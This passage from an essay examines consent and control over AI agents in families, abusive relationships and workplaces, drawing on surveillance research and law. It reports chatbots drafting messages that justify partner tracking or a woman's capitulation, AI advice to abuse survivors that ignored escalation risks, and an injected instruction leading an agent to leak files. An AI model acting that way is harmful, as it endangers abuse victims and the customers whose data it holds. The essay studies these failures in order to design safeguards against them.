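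Parents should have less say over a child's use of agents as the child grows up. A seven-year-old can't judge what an agent might do with a family photo, so asking for her consent would give her a responsibility that belongs to her parents. Leah, who is fifteen, can understand the main risks and has friendships she may reasonably want to keep private. Maria could still forbid Leah's agent to spend money or write to strangers, but reading everything Leah asks it would be harder to justify.

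Companies currently set an age limit, usually 13, the minimum for a linked teenage account on ChatGPT. According to Alzahrani and Sharma, parents link their ChatGPT account to the teenager's through an email invitation. They can then turn off features such as memory and chat history, and are notified if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. For children under 13, Google lets parents control access to Gemini through Family Link, its service for managing children's accounts. An age limit is easy to enforce, but it treats a fifteen-year-old like a thirteen-year-old, and only a parent can adjust for the difference.

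That requires parents to know something about how their children use AI, and many don't. In interviews for *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), most parents thought their children used only ChatGPT or no such tools at all, while the children described using many. Parents do not seem to have become much more aware since. *What Parents Can See* cites a 2026 study in which only about a fifth of parents had talked to their child about appropriate use in the previous six months. *Family-Based Regulation Practices of Children's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 189 parents of school-age children, found that few families had clear rules. Maria may therefore turn on agents for Leah without knowing what Leah already does with AI, and without either of them mentioning it.

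One reason to tell a child that monitoring is on is that the child may otherwise assume chats are private. Alzahrani and Sharma argue that chatbots create an illusion of confidentiality, because a chat feels like a conversation between two people. Children who have learned not to post their troubles online may still type them into a chatbot. A child who knows that a parent can read the chat can at least choose what to write.

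Telling a child each time a parent checks the history may also restrain the parent. In an experiment by Birnholtz and colleagues (2012), summarised by Song and colleagues, people who could check what a partner was doing spied less when the partner could see them checking than when the checking was invisible. The participants were not parents and children, but a mother who knows her daughter will see each visit to the history has a similar reason to look only when she needs to.

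The strongest argument against telling children that they are monitored is that they will go elsewhere. Adults who expected others to read their chats moved to private accounts, and a teenager can do the same on a friend's phone, where a parent would not see signs of danger. The mother in Saudi Arabia might never have learned about the bullying if her child had expected her to read about it. None of the studies described here compares children who knew about monitoring with children who did not, so they don't show how often this happens.

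Secret monitoring is unreliable because it works only until the child finds out. The child then has the same reason to move to another app or device, and a new reason to distrust the parent. Monitoring less and being open about it is a better response. Snapchat lets parents see whom a teenager is friends with but not what they write, and ChatGPT can alert parents that a teenager may be in distress, so they don't have to read every chat. A teenager is more likely to put up with limited monitoring like this than with a parent who reads everything. Secret checks may still be right when a parent has a specific reason to fear for a child's safety, such as signs that an adult stranger is grooming her, but that fear doesn't justify leaving a hidden monitor running for years.

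Agents make this more pressing because they could do the monitoring themselves. In *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), parents and children mostly used AI to answer questions and help with homework, but when they talked about safety at home, they began to imagine agents that would act without being asked. Such an agent could read all of Leah's messages every day, looking for scams or threats. Maria has never had time to do that, which has protected Leah's privacy until now. If Maria turned on an agent like this, she would have to tell Leah what it reads and decide what it should pass on to her.

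## When the administrator is an abusive partner

Maria's family can settle most questions about agents by talking, because nobody in it is afraid of her. In an abusive relationship, someone who asks what an agent reads, or who refuses one, may face threats or violence. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey from 2016 and 2017 which found that 13.5 per cent of women and 5.2 per cent of men had been stalked by an intimate partner. These figures include stalking with and without technology.

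No published study appears to document an abuser using a device-wide agent setting. This is weak reassurance, because Microsoft's switch reached only a test version of Windows in late 2025, and the main studies of technology-facilitated abuse date from 2018 to 2023. Those studies show in detail how abusers use the control they already have, so any prediction about agents has to start with them.

### An attacker who owns the device

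Ordinary device security is designed to stop attackers who are strangers, and it treats whoever owns the device and knows the password as the rightful user. An abusive partner may have bought the device, set it up and learned the password, and may be sitting in the same room.

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York City with 39 women who had survived abuse, and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone or other device. Twenty-seven said that abusers controlled victims' accounts, often through a shared phone plan whose bills can list calls and messages. Some survivors had joined such a plan without knowing this.

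Many victims had also given up their passwords. Twenty-eight participants described people who shared them while the relationship was good, to show that their partner could trust them. Once the relationship turned bad, abusers demanded passwords by threatening, for example, to throw the victim out of the house.

Freed and colleagues call this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who signs in like any other user and does harm using only the product's buttons and menus. They heard 47 accounts of abusers who tracked victims through location services, including those for finding a lost phone. Confirmed spyware came up three times, though 15 participants suspected it. These are counts of how often a subject came up in conversation, so they do not show how common each kind of abuse is.

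Freed and colleagues point out that earlier research on shared accounts, including Egelman, Brush and Inkpen's test of family profiles, assumes that the main user of an account also controls it. In an abusive relationship, the victim may be the only person who uses an account and still have no control over it, so designs that work well in other homes can fail.

Abusers who install software seldom need overt spyware. Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) searched the web and app stores and used machine learning to pick out apps that someone could use to spy on a partner. They found several hundred. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as child safety or finding a stolen phone. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) explains that this legitimate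 purpose makes the apps easy to get. AI agents are also dual-use. Most people will turn one on to save time, so nobody could sensibly ban them as spyware.

### What a clinic found on survivors' devices

*Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest check on what survivors report, because it describes a clinic that examined their devices. The clinic saw 44 survivors in New York over six months. Consultants asked about passwords, phone plans and children's devices, and mapped who could access which account. They also scanned phones for dangerous apps and checked privacy settings by hand.

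They found a problem for 23 of the 44 people. Fourteen had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess. Twelve had logins or trusted devices on their accounts that they did not recognise or knew to be the abuser's. Four were still on a shared phone plan, and only three had possible spyware. One woman's abuser had bought her a tablet and insisted that she sign in to her accounts on it. The scan showed that someone had removed the tablet's built-in restrictions, and she decided to stop using it.

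In most cases the consultants could not prove that the weakness they found explained what the abuser knew. All but one of the clinic's clients had already left the abuser, so the clinic saw few people at the worst stage. Many clients had also replaced or reset their devices, which usually removes spyware. Even so, Havron and colleagues suspect that many abusers don't need spyware because they can sign in.

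### Abuse through the home itself

The best evidence on smart homes comes from Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), who interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates who support survivors for *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*. They collected 39 cases of abuse through connected devices. Spying through cameras or similar devices came up in almost every interview, as did location tracking. Households had often bought the cameras for an innocent reason, such as watching a child or a pet.

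Abusers also learned a lot from devices that few people think of as surveillance tools. The log of a garage door or an alarm shows when someone leaves home and returns. One abuser worked out from a smart speaker when the victim would be at the grocery store, then turned up there. Others used thermostats and lights to harass people. In one home, the flickering lights kept the victim awake and the temperature changes raised the energy bill.

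Victims usually struggled to prove any of this. Most devices kept no record of which user had changed the temperature. One survivor's video doorbell logged each time someone watched the live picture, but a partner with access could delete the entries before the survivor got home. The sample is small, mostly second-hand and mostly from the American Midwest. The cases are still useful because they show in detail how a person with ordinary access can leave someone else unsure what happened.

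### What an agent would add

Suppose Maria were controlling Daniel. In the Windows preview, file permissions would probably keep her agent out of his folders. But they wouldn't protect those folders if she knew his password and signed in as him, because Windows would treat her as Daniel. She could then start an agent in his account and answer its permission requests herself.

Maria could read Daniel's messages from his account without an agent, but an agent could help her learn more in less time. Sixteen of Freed's participants described abusers who looked through a device when the victim was not watching, which may give an abuser only a few minutes. In that time, an agent could condense months of messages, appointments and files into a short answer. It could also use a train timetable, a photograph of a passport and a message to a sister to infer that Daniel is planning to leave.

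In a smart home, the summary could also cover the house. One survivor in the study by Stephenson and colleagues listed the cameras, the garage door and the alarm, and compared living with them to being in jail. Her abuser would have had to check each device, but an assistant connected to all of them could describe her day in a paragraph every evening if the abuser asked.

An agent that can act on a user's behalf could make it easier for an abuser to impersonate a partner. Freed and colleagues heard from a woman whose abuser contacted her potential employers, pretending to be her, and sabotaged the meetings she had arranged. Doing that by hand takes effort and some skill at sounding like another person. An agent working in her account could draw on her past messages, contacts and calendar. Microsoft's Copilot always asks before it sends a message to someone else, but the abuser would be the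 one answering. The account's records might then show that she had approved the message.

The company's safeguards might stop some requests. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, 2026) asked six chatbots to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone who had objected. Four of the six refused fewer than 1 per cent of 1,600 requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them. When the researchers changed only the description of the victim, from a stranger or acquaintance to a wife or long-term partner, those two became 4.4 and 10.8 times as likely to comply. The researchers chose requests that were more likely to get through, so the ratios do not describe everyday use. The increase is still worrying, because the victims here are partners.

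Better refusals would not solve the problem, because most of what an abuser would want from an agent sounds harmless. If Maria asks "What did I agree to this week?" from Daniel's account, her question is identical to one Daniel might ask about his own messages.

Agents would be of little extra use to an abuser who relies on force. At least eight of the survivors Freed and colleagues met had seen an abuser destroy their devices, and no software setting prevents that. An abuser who already runs spyware may also gain less from agents than one who doesn't.

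### When a survivor asks an AI system for help

Survivors could use AI too, since clinics like the one in New York are rare and a chatbot is available at any hour. But standard security advice, such as changing a password, can be dangerous for someone who lives with the attacker.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested how two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, answered survivors' questions. Experts judged 81 per cent of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60 per cent left out critical safety warnings. Some of the 114 survivors who then reviewed answers worried that following them could provoke the abuser.

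Those models are old now, but a later study still found the problem. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues drew 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6 per cent of answers from conversational AI contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3 per cent of web pages and 13.3 per cent of Reddit threads. Every AI system they tested sometimes ignored the risk of escalation.

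Some assistants also help a victim give in. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch asked seven models, in nine languages, to write a woman's apology to her boyfriend for refusing to share her location. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the boyfriend's reasoning as manipulation, then drafted a letter in which the woman agreed to turn on location sharing.

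In these conversations, the woman could still decide not to send the letter, but an agent with access to her settings could carry out its own advice. If she asked it to "make my phone secure", it might remove the abuser's access within seconds, whereas a chatbot's list of steps would leave her time to think. The New York clinic's consultants left devices unchanged until a survivor had talked through the consequences with a professional who knew the case. A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that leaving spyware running would be better in some cases. An agent for survivors would need to be able to find a problem without fixing it.

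### A refusal that the abuser can see

Under Levy and Schneier's principles, Daniel would learn what Maria had turned on, but she would not learn what he had refused. These two protections are hard to combine, because a product that notified both of them of every change would reveal his refusal to her, and one that notified neither would hide her agents from him.

About half of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed said that abusers might notice changes to a device. In one case the police helped a woman remove a tracker from her car, and a new one appeared within days. She found more than ten over several months. Other victims left cameras in place and were careful about what they said, because they judged that safer. Even small signals can provoke an abuser. Freed and colleagues describe a survivor whose abuser raged at her because he could see that she had read his messages.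 She did not know how to turn off the app's read receipts.

Hiding the setting does not always hide the refusal. If Maria had received a daily summary of Daniel's activity for a month and the summaries stopped, she could infer his refusal without a notification. Refusing would be much safer for him before the first summary than after it. This is a strong reason to ask people before a feature starts and to treat no answer as a no.

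Not telling people about monitoring can also harm them. One survivor did not think a partner was watching through the doorbell camera because he denied having access to it on his phone. Someone who does become suspicious may find little guidance. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Srirag, Masood and colleagues, 2025) classified 52,605 pages from 306 Australian websites, including those of government agencies and charities. Of the pages about abuse, fewer than 1 per cent dealt with covert surveillance, economic abuse or long-term control. If a product doesn't tell Daniel that agents are on, he can't count on finding out from anyone else.

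Windows could remove part of the conflict by sending every account the same notice that an administrator had turned on agents, without asking for a reply. Maria would learn nothing about Daniel from the notice, since he would receive it whatever he thought. What happens when he acts on it is a harder problem.

### Designs for someone who cannot refuse openly

A neutral default would keep agents off for each person and make a deliberate refusal look the same as never having answered. In the Windows preview, anyone who opened that page in Daniel's account could see that he had chosen "Never allow." A neutral default would protect him from a partner who checks his settings, but not from one who stands over him and tells him to turn agents on.

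A fixed exclusion could help even then. If no agent on any device could include visits to domestic-abuse websites in a summary, everybody's summary would have the same gap, so it would reveal nothing about Daniel. There is a precedent in rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted in 2023, which require phone companies to leave calls and texts to abuse hotlines out of the logs that customers see. But such a list covers only what its makers thought of, so it could include a hotline but not Daniel's sister.

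Freed and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, in which a victim keeps the abuser's monitoring tool running but chooses which harmless data it reports. Daniel might similarly have an agent leave certain contacts out of every summary. The reports would not suddenly stop, which would reveal a refusal, but a suspicious gap could put him in more danger than refusing openly. Freed and colleagues raise a similar doubt about systems that open harmless files with one password and sensitive files with another, because an abuser might recognise the tool.

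A private status page would tell Daniel which agents are on, who turned them on and what they can reach. Victims in the smart-home study could rarely find this out. But the page is private only if Daniel's account is private too. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) points out that people who watch a partner often have access to shared devices and accounts, including the partner's phone. The page should therefore leave no trace of a visit, and Daniel should be able to open it from a friend's computer or with an advocate's help. Freed and colleagues suggest a similar route for security alerts, which a professional could turn on through a separate portal so nothing shows in the ordinary menus.

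Activity records that the administrator can neither read nor delete would address the doorbell case. They could show Daniel that somebody had used an agent in his account on Tuesday while he was at work. Because an administrator controls the machine, the provider would have to store the record elsewhere, under a sign-in that Maria did not know. The record would also have to be brief, because a detailed account of everything Daniel's own agent had done would give Maria more to read if she got in, much as garage-door logs gave abusers a timetable. A record of who had used his data, and when, would be more useful to him and much less useful to her.

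Such a record might also serve as evidence. Several of the clinic's clients planned to use the consultants' findings in ongoing court cases. Lawyers and police told the researchers that photographs and screenshots were the usual proof, at least in family court. Nine survivors in the earlier New York study said an abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected, which is a good reason to keep a copy out of the administrator's reach.

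The right design also depends on how far someone has got in leaving, so a single "safety mode" could not meet every need. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. During physical control, Daniel needs settings that draw no attention. During an escape, he may need a few hours in which nothing reports on him. One survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications before leaving, which made the departure harder for the abuser to notice. Once Daniel lives elsewhere, he needs to cut Maria off completely, and he may no longer mind if she knows.

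Companies could find many of these problems before release. Freed and colleagues propose safety reviews in which an engineer looks at each new feature from an abuser's point of view. Their example is an app that shows a user's recent locations on its opening screen. This is useful to an abuser and of little use to anyone else, so the company could remove it with almost no loss to other users. An agent that greets its user with a summary of the previous day's activity would fail the same review. The company need not compile this information for an abuser, even if the abuser could still gather it by hand.

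### Legal ways of leaving

Even a survivor who no longer needs to hide that they are leaving may be unable to get control of the devices. One survivor who had separated from an abusive partner asked Amazon to detach the doorbell from his account, but the company said this was impossible without his password. The same survivor tried to put the smart light bulbs in their own name and learned that a court would have to decide this in the divorce. Restraining orders gave limited help because they usually require an abuser to leave the home but don't cover the devices in it. Still, a judge in one case made the abuser give up the code to a thermostat, and in another, prosecutors charged a man who kept using the family's smart speaker after a court had barred him from the house.

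The standard advice is to buy new devices, but this assumes that the survivor has money. A case worker described to Freed and colleagues someone whose abuser pays for their phone and threatens to cut it off, and whose sick grandmother knows only that number.

In the US, the Safe Connections Act, which became law in December 2022, requires mobile phone companies to move a survivor's line off a shared plan within two business days of a valid request, where this is technically possible. The survivor must supply evidence, such as a police report or a signed statement from a social worker, but does not need the account holder's agreement. The company cannot charge a fee. If it intends to notify the account holder formally, it must first tell the survivor when it will do so. The FCC adopted detailed rules in November 2023, and they took effect in 2024. Procedures differ between companies, so a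 survivor would do well to check the current one with an advocate, using a phone that the abuser can't monitor.

Legal protections are beginning to cover cars. Stephenson and colleagues recorded one case in which an abuser tracked a car through its manufacturer's app. Under a California law signed in September 2024, a driver can ask the manufacturer to end another person's remote access. The driver has to show a right to the car or a restraining order, and the company has two business days to comply. In April 2024 the FCC also asked whether the Safe Connections Act could cover connected cars, but that was only a proposal and places no duty on manufacturers. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make cyber-stalking a crime under national law by June 2027. This could help to punish an abuser, but it doesn't give a survivor a quick way off a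 shared account.

The phone law is the best model for agents because it takes the decision away from the account holder. A similar rule for agents would let Daniel ask the provider, on modest evidence, to disconnect his data from Maria's assistant by a fixed date and to warn him before she heard about it. This could work for an online service, where one company controls every account, but it would be much harder on a family PC. If Daniel has only a local account on a computer that Maria administers, no company controls the accounts, and he would have to take his files and stop using the computer.

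Copying his files to another computer would not remove what Maria's agent had already learned. The phone company can separate two lines because each has its own number, but an agent's summary of a marriage mixes both people's messages. Maria would have some claim to keep the summary, since half of the messages were hers.

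## Can employees refuse?

Suppose Daniel handles claims for an insurance company, on a laptop that the company owns and its IT department administers. He is a standard user, much as he is at home. He could give up the family PC if he had to, but he would lose his wages if he gave up the work laptop. The company can also give better reasons than Maria can for deciding on his behalf.

### What an employer controls

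Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, published in November 2026, explains how IT departments can find the agents on employees' computers and limit what those agents do. An administrator who finds an unwanted agent can list the app that hosts it as restricted software. Intune then marks any laptop with that app as breaking the company's rules, and the company can block the whole laptop from protected company files and services, even while the agent is idle.

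If Daniel had installed such an agent to try it out, he could lose access to his claims files until he removed it. He could then ask for a check immediately, and the company can write a message telling him what to fix. The feature, which is in preview, would miss some agents because administrators can't list editor extensions, standalone programs or npm packages, which programmers often use to install tools.

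Administrators can limit what approved agents do through the central policy for Microsoft's execution containers, which earlier in the year was due "soon". They decide which folders an agent may not open, which it may only read and which it may change, and whether it may use the network. If an agent requests more access than the policy allows, Windows refuses and gives it enough information to adjust the request. In Microsoft's example, an agent may work on a project's code but not open the folder that holds credentials. The policy works only with agents that run in these containers, starting with two programming tools, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex CLI.

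Companies can limit copying and saving of work data in supported AI apps on phones, even phones that employees have not enrolled with the company.

A ceiling could protect Daniel too, for example by keeping agents out of a folder that holds his sick notes, but only the IT department can set it. Other policies give him less choice. An employer can turn on Copilot Cowork's automatic actions and prevent staff from turning them off, although Microsoft does not let employers opt workers in to Recall.

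### The employer's case

The employer's case rests partly on ownership, which is clearer here than in a family. The company bought the laptop for its own work, and Daniel accepted it on those terms. The company therefore has a good claim to decide which programs run on the laptop, but a weaker claim to what those programs reveal about Daniel, because owning the laptop doesn't mean owning information about him.

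Security is the better argument. Daniel's files contain other people's accident reports and medical bills, which the company has legal duties to protect. If he connected his own agent and a hidden instruction made it send those files to a stranger, the company's customers would suffer, and they have even less say than he does. Microsoft (2026) listed data leaks, security flaws, broken rules and missing audit records among the risks of agents that staff use without approval. Microsoft sells tools that find these agents, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the risks are real.

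As on the family PC, security is a better reason to block agents, or to limit and record what they do, than to make Daniel use one. Security is also no reason for his manager to read the security records when deciding his bonus.

### Records that also describe the worker

Microsoft's August page describes Shadow AI, a preview feature that shows administrators which unapproved agents their staff use. It can detect seven agents, including OpenClaw and the desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but can block only OpenClaw. For each agent, it shows the dates of first and latest use and the number of devices and users. If the company also uses Microsoft's Global Secure Access service, Shadow AI can show how many internet addresses the agent contacted and how much data the agent sent.

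These details are totals, but in a small firm a total can identify someone. If one person in an office of twelve uses Claude, and the latest use was on Christmas Day, colleagues may be able to work out who it was. Microsoft lists eight roles that can use the page, including some outside the security team, such as Reports Reader and User Experience Success Manager.

A fuller log would reveal more about Daniel. To find out why an agent had emailed a customer's file to the wrong person, investigators would need to know what he had asked for, which files the agent opened and when. The same entries could show that he spent all afternoon on one claim, or asked for help with something he was supposed to know. This is an inference from what an investigation needs, but it is hard to see how a log could help investigators without also making it possible to monitor employees. A company can still limit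 who reads the log and how long it keeps the entries.

Some workplace tools both assist and monitor workers. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot that Burger King put in its workers' headsets. Patty warns them when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. A cashier can't accept the help and refuse the tracking if both come through the same headset.

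Employers may also want records of work in order to build agents. In April 2026 Meta told staff about its Model Capability Initiative, which was meant to teach agents how people use computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, it captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the computers of US-based employees. Meta's technology chief described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Staff were therefore helping to train software that might replace some of them, whether they wanted to or not.

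At first nobody could opt out. By June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition, and that month Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a full exemption, but The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reported that the memo did not explain who would get one. Opponents thought this was not enough, because the software might capture passwords, immigration papers or card numbers. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

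Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Digit.fyi reported that Meta said it had no indication of improper access. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

In this case, one employee's refusal counted for little. Collective pressure won a half-hour pause, and the programme stopped only when the company discovered its own security failure. Workers with less bargaining power would probably win even less. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of the workers' organisation Coworker says the least powerful workers tend to be "testing grounds" for intrusive data collection.

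### What monitoring does to people

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe and record how people do their jobs. Two meta-analyses pool results from many of these studies into overall estimates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples and 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) uses 70 samples from 63 studies.

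Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Sense that privacy is invaded | 0.34 | not studied |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | not studied | 0.09 |

The performance figures, and the first team's figure for satisfaction, are too close to zero to distinguish from no relationship. The other figures are small, except the one for privacy. If the monitored and unmonitored groups were the same size, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 in 100 monitored workers report above-average stress, compared with about 46 in 100 unmonitored workers. That difference is modest for one person but large across a workforce of thousands.

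The 2020 draft found a small gain in how well people did their assigned tasks. The published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), covered 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitoring raises stress whatever form it takes. Two teams working separately reached much the same result, so employers have little evidence that watching people will get more work out of them.

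How an employer uses the records seems to matter. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress where the system gave workers feedback and about zero where it did not. Satisfaction fell most where workers had performance targets or received feedback. Ravid and colleagues found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively. In their draft, monitoring for safety or administration was associated with better task performance (0.20, from ten samples), while monitoring with no stated purpose was not.

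The evidence has weaknesses. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and most come from the United States. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, a task unlike most jobs. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, whereas studies of real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. Workers who can lose their jobs may well find monitoring harder to bear, but most workplace studies did not choose at random whom to monitor. Call centres, where much of this research took place, might be stressful for other reasons. The link between monitoring and harmful behaviour could mean that people resent being watched, or that employers watch more closely where staff already misbehave.

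More recent work mostly describes problems without measuring how common they are. PEROSH (2025), a review by a network of European institutes for safety at work, covers 39 papers and reports from 2022 to 2024. It links managing workers by algorithm with excessive workloads, time pressure and less control over one's own work. A working paper from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, describes similar concerns about mental health, according to People Matters. By contrast, *The power of precision* (2024) found that algorithmic monitoring supported employees' well-being, more so when they could understand how the algorithm worked. The difference may lie in how employers use such systems. Bussewitz describes managers who tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients, a use of monitoring that is unlikely to improve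 well-being.

Employers may also lose control of the records. Bussewitz reports that an investigation by three US universities found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

### Which findings apply to agents

Siegel and colleagues last searched for studies in April 2022, before agents were common at work, so applying the meta-analyses' findings to agents is an inference.

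The studies tested whether people work better when someone watches them, so the performance result applies to an employer who hopes that reading the agent's logs will make staff work harder. It doesn't transfer to an agent that drafts Daniel's letters, because that agent changes the work itself. The agent might save him hours, or he might lose time checking its drafts, and we can't tell which from monitoring research.

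The findings on stress apply best where the logs reach a manager. If Daniel's agent told him each afternoon that he had closed fewer claims than his colleagues, it would combine feedback with a target, which is where Siegel and colleagues found the worst effects on satisfaction. The findings apply less to a log that nobody opens until something goes wrong. Such a log causes Daniel no stress if he has never heard of it, but secrecy is not a solution, because he could not object to the log and might learn of it only in a disciplinary meeting.

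Ravid and colleagues also suggest why an agent's records might feel worse than older kinds of monitoring. They rank monitoring of people's thoughts, feelings or bodily state as the most invasive, followed by location tracking and then task measurement. If Daniel asks an agent to help him tell his manager that he can't cope, the log may record his feelings alongside a count of closed claims, which only measures tasks.

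### Asking staff for consent

An employer could ask each employee for consent before turning anything on. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied whether such consent can be meaningful in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023). They held six discussions of about 90 minutes with 15 people from ten organisations in the US, the UK, Canada and India. The participants included software developers, legal staff and a union organiser.

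The researchers invented an app called Amellio, which collects data through a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their well-being. Nobody has to use it, but managers encourage it. Participants judged its consent form by a standard from Planned Parenthood, a US sexual-health organisation, that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

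They thought Amellio fell short on nearly all of these. Several doubted that anyone could freely refuse a request from the person who controls their pay and, in the US, often their health insurance. One compared it to a warehouse worker agreeing to wear a tracking band because the alternative is to work elsewhere. Some thought even the form's wording assumed the worker would agree. Others pointed out that services ask for consent once, at the start, and offer no obvious way to change it later. Workers also could not share some data and withhold the rest.

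Participants disagreed about whether consent must be enthusiastic. Some said they often accept a product they don't trust because it is useful, and saw nothing wrong with that. They also thought the standard left out accountability for misuse and a benefit in proportion to the data they gave up.

The researchers then showed participants three possible remedies: a clearer form with more choices, a conversation with the manager and one of Amellio's developers, and a government rule on employees' health data. The conversation had the most obvious flaw, because attending it would reveal that a worker had concerns. One autistic participant would not have explained their concerns to a manager, because doing so would have disclosed their autism. Participants suggested group meetings, or a mentor who does not supervise the worker.

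They also proposed leaving the tool off until someone opts in, guaranteeing that refusal carries no penalty, and keeping each person's decision from their manager. Keeping the decision private resembles the concealed refusal that would protect Daniel from a controlling partner, but it is easier to arrange at work, where the IT department can know who has opted in without telling his manager. It would fail if the tool's output revealed his choice, as when everyone else's meeting notes arrive in the agent's format and Daniel's don't. One participant preferred that the employer give staff $500 to spend on their health as they liked and never learn what they bought.

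Fifteen people's views of an imaginary app, Amellio, can't show how often workers feel coerced. The participants were highly educated and most worked in technology, so they probably understood the risks better than a typical employee and may have found it easier to change jobs. If they doubted that they could refuse, warehouse workers have more reason to doubt it. Amellio also resembles an AI agent more closely than most workplace monitoring does, because it offers workers something they might want.

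One participant thought that asking more often would make matters worse, since people tire of questions and give them all the same answer. The participant also pointed to European works councils, which represent a firm's employees, as a barrier to misuse. Relying on them would move the decision from the individual to the group.

### What European law uses instead of consent

American employees have fewer general protections of this kind, though Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that California recently passed four laws limiting automation at work. European Union data protection authorities start from the same doubt as Chowdhary's participants. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, wrote in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear of harm. Employers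 should therefore not normally rely on consent to process staff data.

The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent, and anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Daniel's consent to an agent could meet this test if he could do the same job equally well without it and nobody held his refusal against him. That may be true in the first month, but it becomes less likely as the company raises its targets to match colleagues who use the agent.

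Without consent, the employer needs another legal basis. It can show that the processing is necessary to carry out the employment contract or to meet a legal duty, such as protecting customers' records. Most often it will rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the employee's, and it must use a less intrusive method if one would do. Security logs with restricted access could meet this test, but recording every keystroke to train a product would be much harder to justify. Daniel can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This is close to a right to refuse, although he still has to raise the objection with his employer.

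Germany's Works Constitution Act gives employees a collective say by requiring a works council to agree before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. In 2022 the court applied the rule to Microsoft Office 365 and ruled that the decision belonged to the company-wide works council, because the software allowed monitoring across several sites.

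An agent that logs each employee's requests would almost certainly qualify. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg clarified the rule's limits when it rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT. Staff used it through their own accounts, so the employer received no data about what they did. An employer that detected and recorded such use could not rely on the ruling as easily.

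A works council can ask for things that an employee would hesitate to raise alone, such as a promise that managers will never use agent logs to assess performance. It could have insisted on terms for a programme like Meta's before the recording began. But it decides for everyone, so Daniel could be in the minority that objects to an agreement it signs. It also cannot give up his basic rights, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must still comply with data protection law. Many smaller German firms have no works council.

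The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those meant for hiring, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating their performance. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has already banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would rule out some versions of Amellio.

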